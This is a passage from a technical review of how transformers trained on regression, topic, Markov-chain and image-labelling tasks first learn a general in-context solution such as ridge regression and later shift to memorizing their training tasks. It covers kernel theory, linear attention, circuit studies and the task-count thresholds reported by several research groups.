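This is ridge regression with the list's mean and covariance in place of 0 and the identity. With many tasks, it is almost the same as ordinary ridge. When $M\le D$, the tasks in the list don't vary in at least one direction, so the estimate in that direction stays at their mean no matter how many examples the context contains.

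The third cumulant first enters in full at degree five and the fourth at degree seven, although parts of them can appear earlier. A kernel that learns low degrees first therefore learns mostly from the mean and covariance at first, and only later from the statistics that distinguish the list from a Gaussian.

Turnbull and Simon conclude that generalization in this problem is "really just underfitting the memorizing solution". In their account, the network moves toward the memorizing solution throughout training, and approaching ridge is a stage in fitting it. This explains why a network would first learn a solution that its training objective does not reward and then move away from it. Carroll and colleagues instead describe a competition between two separate regions of weight space.

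The same puzzle exists for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. A diffusion model that fully minimized its training loss could only reproduce its training images. Turnbull and Simon cite earlier evidence that trained diffusion models instead resemble the best noise remover for Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance as the training images.

### How much of ridge has degree three?

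The cumulant argument is exact at every context length, but the argument from polynomial degree is only approximate. For a list with mean zero, the degree-three estimate recovers on average a fraction

$$\frac{K-1}{K+D}$$

of the true task. Turnbull and Simon write this as $L/(L+d+1)$, where $L$ counts the complete examples. In the standard set-up with $D=8$ and $K=16$, the fraction is 62.5%. Ridge recovers about 96% with the same examples, and the degree-three term would need 81 complete examples to reach 90%. A model that stopped exactly at degree three would therefore be far from ridge in most of the transformer experiments described so far.

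Most of the missing part consists of corrections for the difference between $X^\top X$ and a multiple of the identity. The first correction has degree five and recovers a further

$$\frac{(K-1)(D+1)}{(K+D)(K+D+2)}$$

of the task, or about 22% in the standard set-up. The first memorizing terms also have degree five, so degree alone does not guarantee that a model learns all of ridge before it starts to memorize. If the list has no skewness, the memorizing terms of degree five vanish and a kernel can learn this correction first. Turnbull and Simon conjecture that networks with adaptable features often learn it earlier than the kernel theory implies.

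Transformers seem to need an explanation of this kind, because those trained by Raventós and colleagues closely matched ridge regression at $K=16$. If the theory applies to them, the order in which they learn must follow the cumulants more closely than it follows polynomial degree.

### Tests with frozen features

Turnbull and Simon first compared the predicted learning curves with kernel regression on 16 tasks in five dimensions, with seven complete examples per context. Theory and experiment agreed closely up to 50,000 training contexts, the largest number they tried. The memorizing phase lies beyond this range, on the calculated curve, which extends to $10^{12}$ contexts. In this experiment they rescaled the inputs so that $X^\top X$ was a multiple of the identity. This makes ridge exactly proportional to the degree-three sum, so the model can approximate ridge more easily than it could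 with ordinary inputs.

To reach the memorizing phase, they switched to *random-feature networks*, two-layer networks in which the first layer keeps its random initial weights and only the output weights train. With enough hidden units, such a network approximates kernel regression, but it can process fresh contexts one batch at a time.

One experiment used eight tasks in four dimensions and about 3.4 billion contexts. The error on new tasks fell below that of dMMSE between $10^5$ and $10^6$ contexts and was lowest once the network had learned the degree-three term. It rose again after about $10^7$ contexts, as the network learned a degree-five term. The model's features never change, yet it reproduces the transient ridge pattern, so a network can approach the general solution and later lose it without forming new internal circuits. The network learned slowly compared with an exact kernel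 fit, which should need only about $(K-1)^2D^2/2$ contexts, or 200 here, to learn the degree-three term.

Another experiment separates the number of tasks from their statistics. It used four tasks in three dimensions, adjusted to have mean zero and the identity as covariance. These conditions force the tasks to be the corners of a regular tetrahedron, for example

$$(1,1,1),\quad(1,-1,-1),\quad(-1,1,-1),\quad(-1,-1,1).$$

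With 96 complete examples in each context, the degree-three term recovers 96% of a task. The network generalized almost perfectly to new tasks and showed no memorization after more than 800 million contexts. So four tasks can be enough for generalization if they are spread evenly in all directions.

The set-up makes this result easier to obtain. The tetrahedron is skewed, since the product of the three coordinates is 1 at every corner, so the theory predicts eventual memorization. But with such long contexts, the degree-three term has already removed most of the error that memorization could remove. The experiment was also run only once.

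Turnbull and Simon then repeated the sweep with random-feature networks, varying the number of training tasks $M$ from 1 to 1,024, with $D=8$ and 15 complete examples. On new tasks, the networks followed dMMSE up to $M=4$, then moved closer to ridge until about $M=64$. This resembles the transformer result, but Turnbull and Simon stopped each run once it came close to the best degree-three solution, and they estimate that learning degree five would have taken at least 100 times as many contexts. The sweep therefore shows how a better estimate of the mean and covariance helps on new tasks, but it does not test whether having more training tasks prevents or delays memorization.

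### Transformers trained on lists with altered statistics

The most important test is whether the theory predicts anything about networks that can change their features. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on three kinds of task list, each with 256 tasks in eight dimensions. Every list had mean zero and identity covariance, so the lists differed only in their higher cumulants.

| List | Third cumulant (overall size) | Fourth cumulant (overall size) | Behaviour on new tasks |
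|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian draws | about 1.6 | 5.2 to 5.7 | approaches ridge, then memorizes first |
| Symmetric, reduced kurtosis | 0 | 2.39 | approaches ridge, then memorizes later |
| Symmetric, kurtosis removed | 0 | at most 0.002 | approaches ridge and stays there |

The symmetric lists consist of 128 vectors and their negatives, which makes all odd cumulants zero. An optimizer then adjusted the vectors to reach the desired fourth cumulant. Training used Adam with a constant learning rate for 300,000 steps of 64 sequences each, or about 75,000 sequences per task.

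All the transformers had the same number of tasks to memorize, but they began memorizing them at different times. This is strong evidence that task diversity, measured as the number of tasks, does not fully explain when memorization begins, even when the tasks cover all directions equally. The result also extends the kernel theory to transformers, which was not guaranteed because the theory's calculations assume fixed features.

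The comparison between the Gaussian list and the symmetric ones does not isolate kurtosis, because skewness differs too. Comparing the two symmetric lists is cleaner, although the optimizer also penalized their sixth cumulants. The experiment did not include a symmetric list with ordinary kurtosis. The evidence consists of losses, which show that higher-order statistics affect when a transformer memorizes, but not that it builds up dMMSE term by term.

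### What would loss and complexity predict?

Neither Carroll and colleagues nor Wurgaft and colleagues have applied their accounts to these lists, so the following predictions are inferences from their formulas. In both accounts, the time of the shift depends on the loss gap and the complexity gap.

The loss gap is probably similar for the three lists. It comes mostly from the early positions, and by the fifth example dMMSE has usually identified the right task among 256 well-separated ones, whatever the list's kurtosis. Removing the fourth cumulant would then preserve most of dMMSE's advantage but move it into higher-degree terms. One could check this directly, because both predictors have explicit formulas.

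The complexity gap should be similar too, or smaller for the symmetric lists, because each list has 2,048 numbers but a symmetric one can be described with 1,024 numbers and a rule for changing signs. Under these assumptions, both accounts predict that the shift happens at about the same time for all three lists, or earlier for the symmetric ones, but in the experiment it happened later for the symmetric ones.

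This counts against a simple version of either account, in which the length of the list determines complexity. The account based on the learning coefficient is easier to defend, because the coefficient depends on how the network's weights implement a solution, and a list without kurtosis could be harder to implement for reasons other than its length. Training a transformer on such a list until it memorizes and then estimating its learning coefficient would test this. Wurgaft and colleagues measure complexity by compression, so they would have to fit new parameters for each list or change the measure.

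A Bayesian could also reply that the posterior switches at a similar point for every list, but gradient descent takes longer to make the same switch on some of them. The kernel theory suggests why. On an ordinary list, a network can lower its loss a little by learning a rough approximation to dMMSE based on the skewness or kurtosis of the tasks. When these are absent, the first improvement over ridge requires a more complicated function, so gradient descent has less to guide it away from ridge. The two theories would then be compatible, since the Bayesian theory would describe which solution the posterior favours and the kernel theory would describe how training reaches it.

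### Where the kernel theory applies

The derivation relies on Gaussian inputs and linear tasks. It can handle correlated inputs by rescaling them to be uncorrelated and applying the inverse rescaling to the tasks, though a task list that was even in all directions may then become uneven. Turnbull and Simon expect general solutions to be simple parts of memorizing ones in other in-context problems too, but they have not shown this for nonlinear tasks or natural language.

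The formula for the learning curves also assumes that the eigenfunctions behave like independent Gaussian variables. This assumption worked well in experiments with two or more dimensions but failed in one dimension. The theory covers only a prediction at the end of a fixed-length context, while the transformers in most of the earlier experiments make $K$ predictions per sequence, many of them from fewer examples than dimensions.

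Frozen features are the largest difference between the random-feature networks and a transformer. The random-feature networks needed more than $10^7$ contexts to start memorizing eight tasks in four dimensions, whereas the transformers began to memorize 256 tasks in eight dimensions within 19 million sequences. For nonlinear tasks, *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* proves that a model with fixed features needs a context length of order $D^k$ to recover the degree-$k$ part of the task, while a model that learns its nonlinear output function can use all the parts once the context length is of order $D$. The kernel theory therefore predicts the order of events in transformers better than their timing.

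### Linear attention and the threshold at $M=D$

Linear attention is even easier to analyse, but it cannot reproduce the later shift. In the one-layer model that Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025) study in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, the prediction has the form

$$\hat y=\frac{1}{K-1}\,x_K^\top\Big(A\sum_{j<K}y_jx_j+b\sum_{j<K}y_j^2\Big),$$

where training sets the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$. If $A$ is close to the inverse covariance of the inputs and $b$ is close to zero, this is a good estimate for any task when the context is long.

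The model's output remains linear in these two sums however long it trains, so no choice of $A$ and $b$ can produce the exponential weights of dMMSE. In the example with tasks 1 and −1, the model can only produce a straight line, not the curve $\tanh(s/\sigma^2)$. Each sum has degree three after multiplication by the query, so linear attention cannot represent the terms that kernel regression learns in its last phase.

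The model can still do worse on new tasks than on training tasks, and Lu and colleagues use this difference to detect a transition from memorization to generalization. They let the dimension $D$, the context length and the number of tasks $M$ grow in proportion, while the number of training sequences grows as $D^2$. If the contexts are also very long relative to $D$ and training data are plentiful, the difference is proportional to $1-M/D$ for $M<D$ and zero for $M \ge D$. With shorter contexts the transition is smooth, and for large $M$ the difference falls in proportion to $D/M$.

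*Landau theory of quenched criticality in linear in-context learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same model and counts the directions in which its weights can learn. The model has $D(D+1)$ weights, but with very long contexts and ample data, $M$ tasks provide information about only $DM$ independent directions when $M$ is at most $D$. Without a weight penalty, the gradient is zero along the remaining fraction of directions, $1-M/(D+1)$, so training leaves them at their initial values. With four tasks in eight dimensions, this fraction is five ninths.

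This threshold depends on $D$ in roughly the same way as the one Raventós and colleagues measured, but it is far lower. For $D=8$ it is 8 tasks, compared with between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ for their base transformer. The two thresholds mark different events. At $M=D$ the tasks begin to span the space, so a model can learn a general solution from them. The transformer threshold concerns movement towards dMMSE, which is impossible for a model that cannot represent dMMSE.

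Lu and colleagues also found a transition near $M=D$ in a small softmax transformer with two attention blocks, for $D=20$, 40 and 80. The difference in performance between new and training tasks approached zero at a somewhat lower $M$ than in the linear model. They trained this network repeatedly on a fixed set of $10D^2$ sequences, only 4,000 for $D=20$. The network may have had too little data to learn the individual tasks, so the result does not conflict with the much higher threshold.

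Bai and Huang follow linear attention through training and obtain loss curves that superficially resemble a shift to memorization. With ten training prompts in ten dimensions, the training loss falls almost to zero while the test loss rises. With 100 prompts, both losses fall. But each prompt in their experiment has its own task, so the number of tasks equals the number of training sequences, and the memorization is ordinary overfitting to the training prompts. In the version without a weight penalty, the transition to generalization comes after the number of prompts passes $D^2$, the number of weights that matter. In transient ridge, the test loss first falls as the model reaches a general solution and then rises, but the test loss with ten prompts does not follow this pattern.

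## The same shift in topic, Markov-chain and classification tasks

Transformers trained to predict the words of a document, continue a Markov chain or label images also reach a general solution and later shift away from it. The word-prediction task is simple enough that one can calculate how much data each solution needs. For Markov chains and images, researchers have traced the circuits inside the network, which the regression studies described so far did not do.

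### How much data each solution needs

Cagnetta and Christensen analyse the Balls & Urns problem with words in place of balls. The vocabulary has $V$ words, and a topic is a list of $V$ probabilities, one per word. The experimenter draws $M$ topics at random and keeps them fixed. Each document consists of $T$ words drawn independently from one of these topics. The network trains on $n$ documents to predict each word from the words before it.

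The general predictor only counts. If word $a$ has occurred $C_a$ times among the first $t$ words, its predicted probability is

$$\frac{C_a+1}{t+V}.$$

With a vocabulary of three words and the context "a a b", the predictions are 1/2 for a, 1/3 for b and 1/6 for c. This is the posterior mean when every possible topic is equally likely in advance, so it plays the part of ridge. The memorizing predictor knows the $M$ topics $p_1,\dots,p_M$ and averages them:

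$$\sum_{z=1}^{M}\gamma_z\,p_z(a),\qquad \gamma_z\propto\prod_b p_z(b)^{C_b}.$$

Cagnetta and Christensen call this predictor "specialised" because it stores topics rather than documents. As in regression, its advantage is largest early in the context. It can identify the topic from only about $\log M$ words, while the excess loss of the general predictor falls slowly, as $(V-1)/(2t)$.

To see how much data memorizing takes, suppose a learner can already tell which training documents share a topic. Each topic then has about $nT/M$ words of training data. Estimating $V-1$ free probabilities from $m$ words costs about $(V-1)/(2m)$ in loss, so the learner's excess over the memorizing predictor is

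$$\frac{M(V-1)}{2nT}.$$

This is half the number of parameters in the topic set, divided by the number of training words. There must therefore be more training words than parameters before memorizing is worthwhile.

The same law holds for an ideal Bayesian learner that must infer the topics. Its excess loss on a new document, summed over the document's words, equals the information the document provides about the topics. The total information about $d$ parameters grows as $\frac d2\log n$, so one more document adds about $d/(2n)$. Setting $d=M(V-1)$ and dividing by $T$ gives the same formula.

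The general predictor is linear in the counts, apart from the division that makes the probabilities add up to one. A learner that has to find this rule from data must estimate about $V^2$ numbers, which describe how the count of each word affects the probability of each other word. This costs about $V^2/(2nT)$. If $G$ is the average gain of the general predictor over treating all words as equally likely, the rule becomes worth using at about

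$$n=\frac{V^2}{2TG},$$

and the number of topics does not appear.

For $V=32$ and $T=128$, the gain is about 0.23 nats per word, so the general rule becomes worthwhile after about 17 documents. With 512 topics, the number of training words reaches the number of parameters at about 128 documents, which leaves a range of about 17 to 128 documents for the general solution. With 16 topics, it does so at 4 documents, and memorizing comes first. The two thresholds are equal at about 70 topics.

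The argument for the general predictor is the weaker half of the theory. The $V^2$ figure depends on assuming that the learner searches among linear rules, and Cagnetta and Christensen do not prove that a transformer does this.

Their Bayesian learner suggests another reason for the same order of events. It is given the distribution from which topics are drawn, so its best prediction before training on any documents is exactly the general one, and it moves towards the memorizing predictor as it learns the list of topics. In regression, a learner given the Gaussian task distribution would likewise start at ridge and end at dMMSE, without a separate penalty on complexity. A transformer is not given the task distribution, so its early approach to ridge still needs an explanation.

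### The match with trained transformers

Cagnetta and Christensen trained one-block transformers on corpora of many sizes. They rescaled the loss on training topics so that 1 was the loss from treating all words as equally likely and 0 was the loss of the memorizing predictor. The curves for twelve combinations of $V$ and $M$ coincided when plotted against $nT/(MV)$, and the excess loss shrank in inverse proportion to the number of training words. On new topics, the loss fell at the predicted scale, which does not depend on $M$, and rose again once the training words outnumbered the parameters. They fitted no constants to the networks, whereas the fitted Bayesian model of the same task needs three.

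The transformers also needed a corpus that grew only as $M$, whereas classical methods that recover topics from the correlations between words need one that grows as $M^2$.

However, each point on these curves comes from a separate set of networks, with width, learning rate, batch size and training length tuned for that point and training stopped at the lowest validation loss. Training could also repeat the same documents many times. The theory therefore gives the smallest amount of data from which a network could memorize.

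Regression networks pass that point long before they memorize. Carroll and colleagues' 128-task network had trained on over 200,000 noisy labels for each number in its task list by the time it began to move away from ridge. The delay must therefore come from how slowly gradient descent turns the available information into weights, not from a shortage of data. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that a network will inevitably lose the general solution as the corpus grows, unless its size or training budget prevents this. In the regression runs, the training budget is the first of these limits to take effect.

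### Four predictors for Markov chains

The next state in a Markov chain depends only on the current one. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) drew between 4 and 2,048 chains at random, each with 10 states, and trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 512 states. They compared the transformers with four predictors.

| | Based on how often each state occurs | Based on pairs of neighbouring states |
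|---|---|---|
| General | predicts states in proportion to their frequency in the sequence | estimates from the sequence which states follow the current one |
| Memorizing | uses the frequencies to identify the training chain | uses the pairs to identify the training chain |

Pairs contain all the useful information about a chain, so of the four predictors, the pair-based memorizing one is best on training chains and the pair-based general one is best on new chains.

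With 128 training chains, the error on new chains dropped sharply after about 600 steps and later rose again, while the error on training chains did not rise. Park and colleagues fitted a weighted average of the four predictors to each network, using only sequences from the training chains. The fit was almost exact. The same weights also predicted the later rise in error on new chains, which is better evidence for the account than the fit.

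The order of events is more complicated than in regression. At intermediate numbers of chains, Park and colleagues describe networks that start closer to the memorizing predictors, move to the pair-based general one, and then slowly move back. In one variant with 128 chains, the frequency-based memorizing predictor dominated long before either pair-based predictor appeared. So a crude form of memorization can come before the best general solution. The closest equivalent in regression is the early stage when the network predicts with the average training task, though this makes much less use of the list.

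Making the network four times as wide raised the number of chains needed for the pair-based general solution from 64 to 1,024. Park and colleagues infer that the wider network memorizes sooner, since the general method should be no harder for it. Capacity has a similar effect on the threshold in regression. When the chains had only two states, even 2,048 of them hardly ever produced the general solution. Each such chain has just two free probabilities, so even a long list of them is easy to store.

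### The circuits behind the predictors

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* traces the circuits for all four predictors in a two-layer transformer. The method replaces the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average and measures how much the output changes.

The pair-based general predictor uses an *induction head*, a circuit that spans two attention layers. In the first layer, each position copies the state before it. In the second, the current position attends to earlier positions whose copied state matches its own state, and averages the states at those positions. If the current state is A, and earlier As were followed by B twice and C once, the circuit outputs B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3.

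In the memorizing circuit, the first layer turns every pair of neighbouring states into a vector, and the second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence. The average is a *task vector*, which indicates the chain that produced the sequence. The last feed-forward block combines this vector with the current state and outputs the transition probabilities stored for that chain. When the experimenters inserted the task vector from a sequence of chain B into a sequence of chain A, the network predicted according to chain B.

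Could a regression network contain something similar? Both of its ideal predictors can be computed from sums over the examples. The ridge formula uses $X^\top y$ and $X^\top X$. In dMMSE, the logarithm of the weight on task $w_i$ is, apart from a term common to all tasks,

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left(w_i^\top X^\top y-\tfrac12\,w_i^\top X^\top X\,w_i\right),$$

which uses the same two sums. For $D=8$ they contain 44 different numbers. A network could therefore encode and average its examples in the same way throughout training, and change only the last step, where it turns the sums into a prediction. The move from ridge to dMMSE would then be a change in one part of a circuit, and not the replacement of one circuit by another.

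The Markov-chain results make this more plausible. A reduced network with only the averaging circuit and no induction head memorized when there were few chains. With very many chains and a task vector of at least about 100 numbers (one for each of the $10\times10$ transitions), it approached the pair-based general predictor. But this is an inference from another task. Exchanging the averaged vectors between regression sequences, as in the experiment with chains A and B, would test it directly.

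### A threshold of speed and a threshold of capacity

The same paper separates two thresholds in the number of chains. The lower one, at about 94 chains, depends on which circuit forms first. Memorizing takes longer with more chains, but the induction head takes about the same time to form regardless. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gains influence over the output, and the other then receives weaker gradients and learns more slowly. Among 64 runs near this threshold that differed only in random seed, the induction head formed early in some and had not formed after 50,000 steps in the others.

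Two interventions support this explanation. Slowing the learning of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold. A limit on storage would not explain this, since the slowdown did not change what the network could compute. Supplying the last feed-forward block with the identity of the chain, which speeds up memorization, raised the threshold about tenfold.

The paper also explains why the induction head forms reliably even though its two parts, a first layer that copies the previous state and a second layer that looks for matches, are of little use without each other. Weak statistical patterns in the data push training toward both parts. For example, a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps before, so a little attention to the previous state improves predictions. As the paper's theory predicted, removing this pattern from a simplified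 model's data made attention to the previous state grow with the square of training time instead of linearly.

Between the two thresholds, networks first generalize and then memorize. The upper threshold is the number of chains above which they never memorize, and the estimate for it is about 7,000. This number is an extrapolation. The time between the appearance of the general solution and the first sign of memorization grew steeply with $M$, and the best-fitting curve,

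$$\Delta\tau\propto(M_2-M)^{-2},$$

becomes infinite at $M_2\approx 7{,}000$. A separate extrapolation, from the share of chains that networks manage to memorize, gives about 5,000.

In the reduced network, the limit came mainly from the step that turns a task vector into transition probabilities. Removing one hidden layer from that step lowered the threshold tenfold, while adding one to the step that encodes the pairs made almost no difference. These results support an explanation based on capacity, but no run can show that a network will never memorize, and the training loss was still falling slowly at large $M$. Researchers disagree about which of the two limits regression networks run into.

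### Transience in image classification

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper devoted to this loss of in-context learning. Chan and colleagues had observed some of this loss a year earlier, but on data where the context did not always contain the answer, so the network had to memorize.

In the 2023 experiments, each sequence contains eight images of handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth image to label. Three of the eight show the same character as the ninth. The labels of the 1,600 characters stay fixed throughout training, so the network can either copy a label from the context or remember it. To distinguish copying from remembering, Singh and colleagues tested the network on sequences in which the characters had new, arbitrary labels. Accuracy on this test rose, then fell back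 towards chance, while the training loss kept decreasing. Chan and colleagues had stopped training at 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked.

More characters slowed the decline, as more tasks do in regression. Depth had no consistent effect, but the decline was slower in wider networks. L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, seemed to eliminate the decline. When Singh and colleagues applied weight decay to one part of the network at a time, it helped in the feed-forward layers and the image encoder but not in the attention layers. This suggests that the memorized labels compete with the copying circuit.

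Unlike in regression, copying from the context is enough to label every training image correctly, so memorizing can lower the loss only by increasing the network's confidence. Ridge regression makes avoidable errors whenever the context is short, so it is easier to explain why a network moves away from ridge regression than why it stops copying labels.

### Strategies that share a circuit

Some of the same researchers examined the change inside a two-layer, attention-only network in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025). Each sequence has only two labelled images before the last one. The final strategy was a hybrid, in which the network had memorized which label belongs to a character but could output that label only if it appeared in the context. When neither context label was right, accuracy stayed close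 to chance.

Both strategies use the same second layer, which finds a label in the context and copies it to the output. The first layer changes during training. Early on, each label position attends to the image before it, so the second layer can match that image with the last one. Later, each position attends mostly to itself, and the second layer matches the last image with a remembered label. To check this, the researchers gave every checkpoint the second layer from the end of training, and this hardly changed the behaviour of checkpoints after the initial plateau. Freezing the first layer at a given step stopped any further shift between the strategies.

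The shared layer also explains why copying appears at all. A network trained on data with new labels in every sequence, where only copying works, learned very slowly, but it learned quickly when given the second layer of a network that had finished ordinary training. The hybrid strategy therefore helps copying to form even though the two compete, a relation that Singh and colleagues call "coopetition".

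They describe it with a small model in which gradient descent learns four vectors. The vectors $b$ and $c$ stand for the shared second layer, $a$ for the first layer's part in copying and $d$ for its part in the hybrid strategy. With stars marking the correct values, the loss is

$$\big(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^*-a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\mu\big)\,\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^*-d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2.$$

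Each strategy is modeled as a product, so all its parts have to be right together. The last term penalizes having both $a$ and $d$, and $\mu$ is the disadvantage of copying that remains even when it works perfectly. The product for $d$ is longer than the one for $a$, so $d$ takes longer to learn. In simulations, $a$ grows first and later shrinks to zero as $d$ takes over. If $\mu=0$, then $a$ persists.

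Copying is probably at a disadvantage because it requires the network to match two different drawings of the same character. If so, copying should last longer when the two drawings are identical. When the matching image in the context was identical to the last image, the small network kept copying until the end of training. Copying in a 12-layer network also showed no sign of decline, although even with ordinary data its decline was incomplete by the end of the run.

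In regression, $\mu$ would correspond to the loss gap between ridge and dMMSE, which is positive for every finite list. The small model would then predict that ridge always gives way to dMMSE with enough training. The two predictors could plausibly share circuitry too, since both can use the same sums. If dMMSE needs those sums, learning to compute them would bring the network closer to both solutions, and the network could implement ridge as soon as a simple last step had formed. One could test this by moving the later layers of a network that has reached dMMSE into an early checkpoint, or by freezing the early layers at the critical time.

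### Circuits that learn at different speeds

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, assume the opposite, that the two strategies use separate circuits. Their data consist of $M$ random vectors, each with a fixed label of +1 or −1. The network receives $K=100$ labelled vectors and must then label a copy of one of them. In their theory, a feed-forward network stores labels, an attention layer copies them, and the output is the sum of the two contributions.

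Two numbers describe the attention layer: $\beta$, which sets how sharply it picks out the matching vector, and $w$, the weight it gives to the copied label. Near the start of training, they change as

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\frac{c}{K}\big(e^{\beta}-c'w\big),\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}=\frac{c}{K}\,w\,e^{\beta}.$$

Here $c$ is the average probability that the memory assigns to the wrong label, and $c'$ lies between 0 and 1. $c$ starts at about 1/2. As the memory improves, $c$ falls and copying develops more slowly. If the memory becomes perfect first, copying never develops.

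The time required for copying grows in proportion to $K$. In separate measurements, Nguyen and Reddy found that the time required for memorization grows as $M^{0.7}$. The two times are equal when $M$ is proportional to $K^{1/0.7}$, or about $K^{1.43}$. In trained transformers, the threshold grew as $K^{1.41}$, so doubling the number of examples, $K$, raises it by a factor of about 2.7. The feed-forward network could store all the lists they tried, up to 50,000 items, so limited capacity cannot be the cause of this threshold.

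Once copying works, the loss is approximately

$$c''e^{-w}+\frac{\lambda w^2}{2},$$

where $c''$ decreases as the memory improves and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on $w$. The factor $e^{-w}$ makes further memorizing extremely slow, because copying has already removed most of the error. Without the penalty, $w$ keeps growing and copying persists. With it, $w$ shrinks as memory makes copying less useful, and eventually copying disappears.

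In Nguyen and Reddy's experiments, copying disappeared only when they penalized the attention layer more heavily than the feed-forward network. This does not fit the 2023 image experiments, in which Singh and colleagues saw the same decline without regularization. Nguyen and Reddy suggest that it is hard to separate how a penalty on all the weights affects each circuit, but that does not explain the decline in runs without a penalty. A lasting disadvantage of copying, like $\mu$ in the small model, would explain it.

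The part about speed applies to regression more easily than the part about penalties. A race between circuits could explain why networks trained on very short task lists go straight to dMMSE. Once a network has reached ridge, little error remains, so the signal for learning the list is weak. This would slow memorization for the same reason as the factor $e^{-w}$. But the signal never vanishes, so the network can move to dMMSE without a penalty. In the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, weight decay in fact favoured the general solution.

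### Language models trained on text

None of these studies reports the shift in a language model trained on text. The closest experiment, by Singh and colleagues in 2023, replaced the images with word vectors from the LLaMA language models. The vectors were grouped into 3,200 classes. Whenever in-context learning appeared, it later declined, and sooner than with images. But the networks were still small transformers trained to label items.

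They noted at the time that nobody had documented the decline in large language models, and suggested this might be because text contains a very large number of different words, most of them rare. In their experiments, more classes slowed the decline, and a moderately uneven mix of common and rare classes delayed it. A language model might therefore need much more training before it lost the ability, and its developers might not notice, because the training loss would keep improving.

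Language models contain some of the components. Induction heads were first identified in these models, and other researchers have found vectors in them that represent the task in a prompt. Neither finding shows that one solution replaces another during training. Measuring that would require testing a model's checkpoints on prompts where the context contradicts what the model has learned, such as prompts with swapped labels. The result would still be harder to interpret than in regression, because for web text nobody can write down the two ideal predictors and calculate how far the model is from each.

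## Why the shift to memorization stops when tasks are many

In the Bayesian account of transient ridge, training on many tasks can delay memorization but not prevent it, because with enough data the lower training loss of dMMSE outweighs its complexity. Any network that can express dMMSE should therefore eventually adopt it. But in every regression study that varied $M$, networks trained on enough tasks finished training close to ridge.

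Carroll and colleagues consider four explanations and reach no firm conclusion. The network may lack capacity, it may need more training, it may lose the ability to change, or gradient training may differ from Bayesian inference. The Bayesian account can accommodate the first two, but if either of the others is right, the account describes only part of what happens. Other researchers have suggested that the time needed to memorize grows without bound, or that a longer list of tasks has weaker statistical irregularities to learn from.

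### What each study calls a threshold

For eight-dimensional tasks, the reported thresholds range from a few hundred tasks to more than 16,000, though the studies do not all measure the same thing.

| Study | What marks the threshold | Network | Threshold in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues | more data stops moving the network away from ridge | 8 layers, width 128 | 16,384 to 32,768 |
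| Raventós and colleagues | the same | 4 layers, width 64 | 2,048 to 4,096 |
| Panwar and colleagues | final loss on new tasks matches ridge | 8 layers, width 128 | 2,048 to 4,096 |
| Carroll and colleagues | final predictions are close to ridge | 2 layers, width 512 | 256 to 362 |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | network is halfway between ridge and dMMSE | width 64 | rises with training time |

Panwar and colleagues used the same architecture and training schedule as the larger network in the first row, so the eightfold difference between the two values probably comes mostly from how each value is defined. A network can resemble ridge regression at the end of training even though more data would still move it slightly away from that solution.

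In Carroll and colleagues' runs, the loss on new tasks was lowest near the end of training when there were 1,024 tasks or more, and between steps 28,300 and 39,900 when there were 362, 512 or 724. If the threshold is the number of tasks above which further training no longer moves the network away from ridge, it lies between 724 and 1,024 in these runs. However, the loss rose so little after its minimum that the rise may be sampling error.

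Even when both networks are judged by their final behaviour, the eight-layer network needs about ten times as many tasks as the two-layer one to end near ridge. The number of weights does not explain this, since the two-layer network has 2.65 million and the eight-layer one has only about 1.6 million in its layers. Label noise probably does not explain it either, because the two-layer network trained with half the noise variance, which makes tasks easier to identify and should favour memorization.

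Depth and the learning rate are more likely causes. Raventós and colleagues found that adding layers to their small model raised its threshold. They also let the learning rate peak at 0.001 in most runs and then lowered it to zero, whereas Carroll and colleagues kept it at 0.003 until the end. A high constant rate keeps the weights fluctuating, which could stop a network from settling into a solution that requires precise values. Training one architecture under both schedules would show how much of the difference the learning rate explains.

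### Are networks above the threshold still moving?

Raventós and colleagues found that more training brings networks above the threshold closer to ridge. Wurgaft and colleagues say in an appendix that they refute the claim that such networks move only towards ridge. Their networks, trained on 256 and 512 regression tasks, kept generalizing for all 100,000 steps, but the relative distance, which is 0 at ridge and 1 at dMMSE, kept rising. The networks came closer to both predictors in absolute terms, but they approached dMMSE faster.

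A network can approach ridge and memorize at the same time. Let $V$ be the mean squared distance between ridge and dMMSE. One can split a network's predictions into a point on the line between the two predictors, a fraction $p$ of the way from ridge to dMMSE, and a remaining error at right angles to that line, with mean square $e^2$. The squared distances are then

$$d^2_{\text{ridge}}=p^2V+e^2,\qquad d^2_{\text{dMMSE}}=(1-p)^2V+e^2.$$

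If relative distance is calculated from these squared distances, $e^2$ cancels and the result is exactly $p$. For example, if $V=1$ and training raises $p$ from 0.05 to 0.20 while $e^2$ falls from 0.10 to 0.02, the squared distance to ridge falls from about 0.10 to 0.06. It falls even though the network is now four times as far along the line from ridge towards dMMSE, because the network has lost error unrelated to the choice between the two predictors.

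The distance to ridge therefore detects early memorization poorly, since $p=0.05$ adds only 0.0025 to it. Relative distance is more sensitive, and general improvement does not systematically raise it. To see why, take any predictor $h$ that contains no information about the particular list. Then $pV$ is the average of $(h-\text{ridge})(\text{dMMSE}-\text{ridge})$ over training sequences. On those sequences dMMSE is the conditional mean of the label $y$, so $y$ can replace dMMSE in this average. Averaging also over all the lists the experimenter might have drawn gives an average over Gaussian tasks. Ridge is the conditional mean of $y$ for those tasks, so the result is zero.

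A single list can still give a nonzero value by chance, so a good control would be to calculate $p$ with the same list for a network trained on unlimited tasks. If $p$ rises for the network trained on 512 tasks but not for the control, the first network has learned something about its list.

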